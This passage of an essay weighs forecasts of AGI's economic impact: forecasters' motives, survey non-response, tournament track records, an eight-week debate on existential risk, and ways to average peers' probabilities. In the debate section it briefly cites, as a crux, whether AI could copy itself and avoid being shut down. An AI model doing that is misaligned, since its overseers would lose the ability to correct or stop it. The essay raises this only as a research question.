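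Something similar happens among people who study AI risk for reasons other than money. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a writer whose skills had already brought wealth and respect says the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which work on existential risk seemed to offer. That is one person's account, but the motive is probably not rare. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Stefan Schubert points out that people who consider AI less important also debate it less, so others seldom notice them.

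Even people with no such motives can end up in a group that agrees too much. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) relays Philip Trammell's explanation that people who are unconvinced by the first argument for an unusual claim usually stop there, and only those it convinced go on to the next. Suppose the case for a claim has five arguments, each of which convinces 80% of the people who hear it. Out of 1,000 people, 410 reach the last argument and 328 accept it. Four in five of those who know the whole case therefore believe the claim, whether or not it is true, although two thirds of the original group dropped out. Each sceptic also left over an argument that most of its hearers accepted, so every sceptic's objection looks weak by itself.

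A commenter called Raemon replied that the critics of AI risk had engaged with the arguments, but badly, and that reading their replies over four years had made the case for AI risk more convincing. Reading the critics is a sensible but incomplete check, because someone who has already accepted four of the arguments will probably judge the critics more harshly than a newcomer would.

Sceptics have interests too. A professor who forecasts explosive growth risks looking foolish to colleagues, and a writer known for criticising hype loses an audience by changing sides. People whose skills AGI could make worthless have a reason to hope that it doesn't. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen called people who warn about AI naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, and that two prominent critics of the industry traced its optimism to an authoritarian political ideology.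 Motives like these are a reason to give a person's conclusion less weight, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by inviting people systematically, but few of those invited take part. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) completed its survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two of the 69 in the final sample came from a list of especially well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region barely changed the results, but it could not correct for any difference in opinion between participants and non-participants that was unrelated to either.

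One of the superforecasters in that survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, suspects such a difference between the AI experts who took part and those who didn't. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) points out that the researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry and only 30 took part. Perhaps only employees who expected little from AI were willing to leave their work for a day. That would explain why the survey's AI experts forecast growth of just 5.3% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. This is a guess, though, and one could about as easily guess the opposite, since people who find AI exciting may be keener to answer questions about it.

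### Forecasts of what AI could do

We can compare these groups by their past forecasts, without judging their motives. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

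| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results would favour the specialists' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one if they were independent. But they all depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by less than four to one.

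Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Specialists also expected more progress in green technology, and there their forecasts were further off. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So the specialists may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid progress in general, and AI did progress rapidly.

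The green forecasts may also be the better guide to economic effects, because much of what AGI might do for output would require investment, as carbon capture does. Companies have to build capture plants and find someone to pay for them, whereas an AI system can pass an exam as soon as it has the ability.

The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues surveyed in 2025 has also underestimated AI, particularly in mathematics. The experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median estimate was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

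AI met that description twice in 2026. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Computers have checked both proofs.

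Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this alone would not discredit the median expert. But other forecasts from the panel have also been too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder still. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

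People who run AI companies did better on mathematics. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. But they have also made forecasts that were too early. Anthropic's Dario Amodei forecast that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, which one of the panel's experts called "a fantastic dud". Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, did not expect AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers until 2027.

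### Forecasts of jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are harder to score, because few of them have come due.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2025 | 2026–2030 | 4.0% in the United States |
| Elon Musk | AI and robots replace all jobs | August 2025 | 2030 | Most adults still work |
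| Median expert on the panel | White-collar jobs grow by 2% in six years | 2025 | End of 2030 | About 700,000 fewer than in April 2023 |
| Median economist | American output grows 2.5% a year | 2025–26 | 2029 | Too early to tell |

The unemployment rate comes from HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). About ten million more Americans would have to be looking for work for the rate to reach even 10% by May 2030. Companies had blamed only 208,000 layoffs on AI by October 2026, according to the Fortune article on Goldman Sachs's figures. Amodei's forecast was about what "could" happen within one to five years, so it has not failed, but nothing so far suggests that it will come true.

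Layoffs are an incomplete measure, since firms can also stop hiring. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, almost entirely because firms hired fewer people. AI is one possible cause, according to the research behind the estimate. Some of the decline predates the panel's forecast, but if the decline continues, the panel will have been too optimistic about these jobs.

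There is even less evidence about forecasts of very fast growth, because most of those now under discussion concern the 2030s or later. Fisher and Severini describe one we can already check. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. American output grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. This counts against simple extrapolation and, to some extent, against Roodman's curve, but hardly against arguments about machines replacing labour, because Adams made no such argument.

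Expecting little change has therefore produced good forecasts of the economy so far, but poor forecasts of AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also could not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions concerned rare or slow events. But a rule of always predicting no change will miss the start of any transition.

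### What success on capabilities says about economic effects

People who expected fast progress in AI have earned some trust about when AGI will arrive, but much less about what it would do. Suppose an optimist gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, an 80% chance of changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A sceptic puts both figures at 30%. The optimist's overall chance of AGI having that large an effect is 72%, and the sceptic's is 9%. If the sceptic adopts the optimist's 90% because of the optimist's better record, the 9% rises to 27%. The rest of the gap comes from their different views of AGI's effects, on which the optimist has no record.

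In the survey of economists and AI experts, differences over how fast AI would progress explained 0.3% of the variation in forecasts of growth to 2030, while differences over how much the economy would grow at a given level of progress explained 16.1%.

*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* objects that AI's abilities and effects cannot be separated so neatly over more than about ten years. Sufficiently capable AI could start companies and staff them with AI, instead of waiting for existing firms to adapt. Its author's median forecast was growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, compared with about 2.5% for economists and other superforecasters. If this objection is right, forecasters' records on capabilities count for more, because someone who underestimates AI's abilities will also underestimate how quickly it spreads.

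The recent successes weaken some reasons for expecting a small effect, such as the belief that machines could never do original research. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence about whether robots will remain expensive or whether people will keep paying for human carers. A forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, as regulators and city governments decide one by one what to allow. That view fits both the surprises in mathematics and the ordinary unemployment figures.

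In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who did well on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than those who did badly. Their record therefore gives no reason to prefer either side on those risks, and the same may be true of AGI's economic effects.

### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion might settle the dispute if records cannot. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. It counted both human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

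For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics may not have caused that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

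Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. The most useful question they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Few participants would have changed their minds because of AI's economic effects over the next few years, such as a boom or a wave of layoffs.

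The remaining disagreement was mostly about starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Very similar assumptions divide people over AGI's economic effects, where one side starts from 150 years of steady growth and the other from what machines that replace labour could do.

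Although the project was about catastrophe rather than output, participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. That change would surely be larger than the Industrial Revolution, so even people who thought an AI catastrophe this century extremely unlikely mostly expected AI to have an enormous effect eventually.

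The organisers picked only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the project cannot show how often discussion changes minds. But its results make it unlikely that either side holds its view only because it has never heard the other's case.

### How much the choice of peers matters

Someone who still wants to defer has to turn other people's opinions into a number. Suppose they are 90% sure that AGI would have at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and they trust a group of peers exactly as much as their own reasoning. If the peers put the chance at 35%, the average of the two probabilities is 62.5%.

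The person could average log-odds instead. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 90% is odds of 9 and 35% is odds of about 0.54. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of

√(9 × 0.54) ≈ 2.2

or a probability of about 69%. This method gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, which is right if they have strong evidence and wrong if they are merely overconfident.

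The choice between the two formulas matters less than whom the person counts as peers and how much weight those peers get. The person starts at 90% in every case in the table below.

| Peers' view | Own view gets half the weight: probabilities | Own view gets half the weight: log-odds | Own view gets a fifth: probabilities | Own view gets a fifth: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 26% | 21% |
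| 35% | 62.5% | 69% | 46% | 49% |
| 60% | 75% | 79% | 66% | 68% |
| 80% | 85% | 86% | 82% | 82% |

Switching formulas never changes the result by more than about six points. Replacing peers who say 10% with peers who say 80% raises it by 35 points or more, and by around 60 when the person's own view counts for only a fifth. Giving more weight to others therefore makes it more important to choose them well. People who defer to the staff of AI companies can reach the opposite conclusion from people who defer only to economists who doubt that growth will change.

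Even if everyone agrees on who the peers are, those peers may have answered a different question. The 35% in this example is the expert panel's figure for AI of any kind by 2040. If the panel were asked to assume that AGI arrives by then, its figure could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. Averaging the two views with equal weight would leave the person somewhere between 62.5% and 95%.
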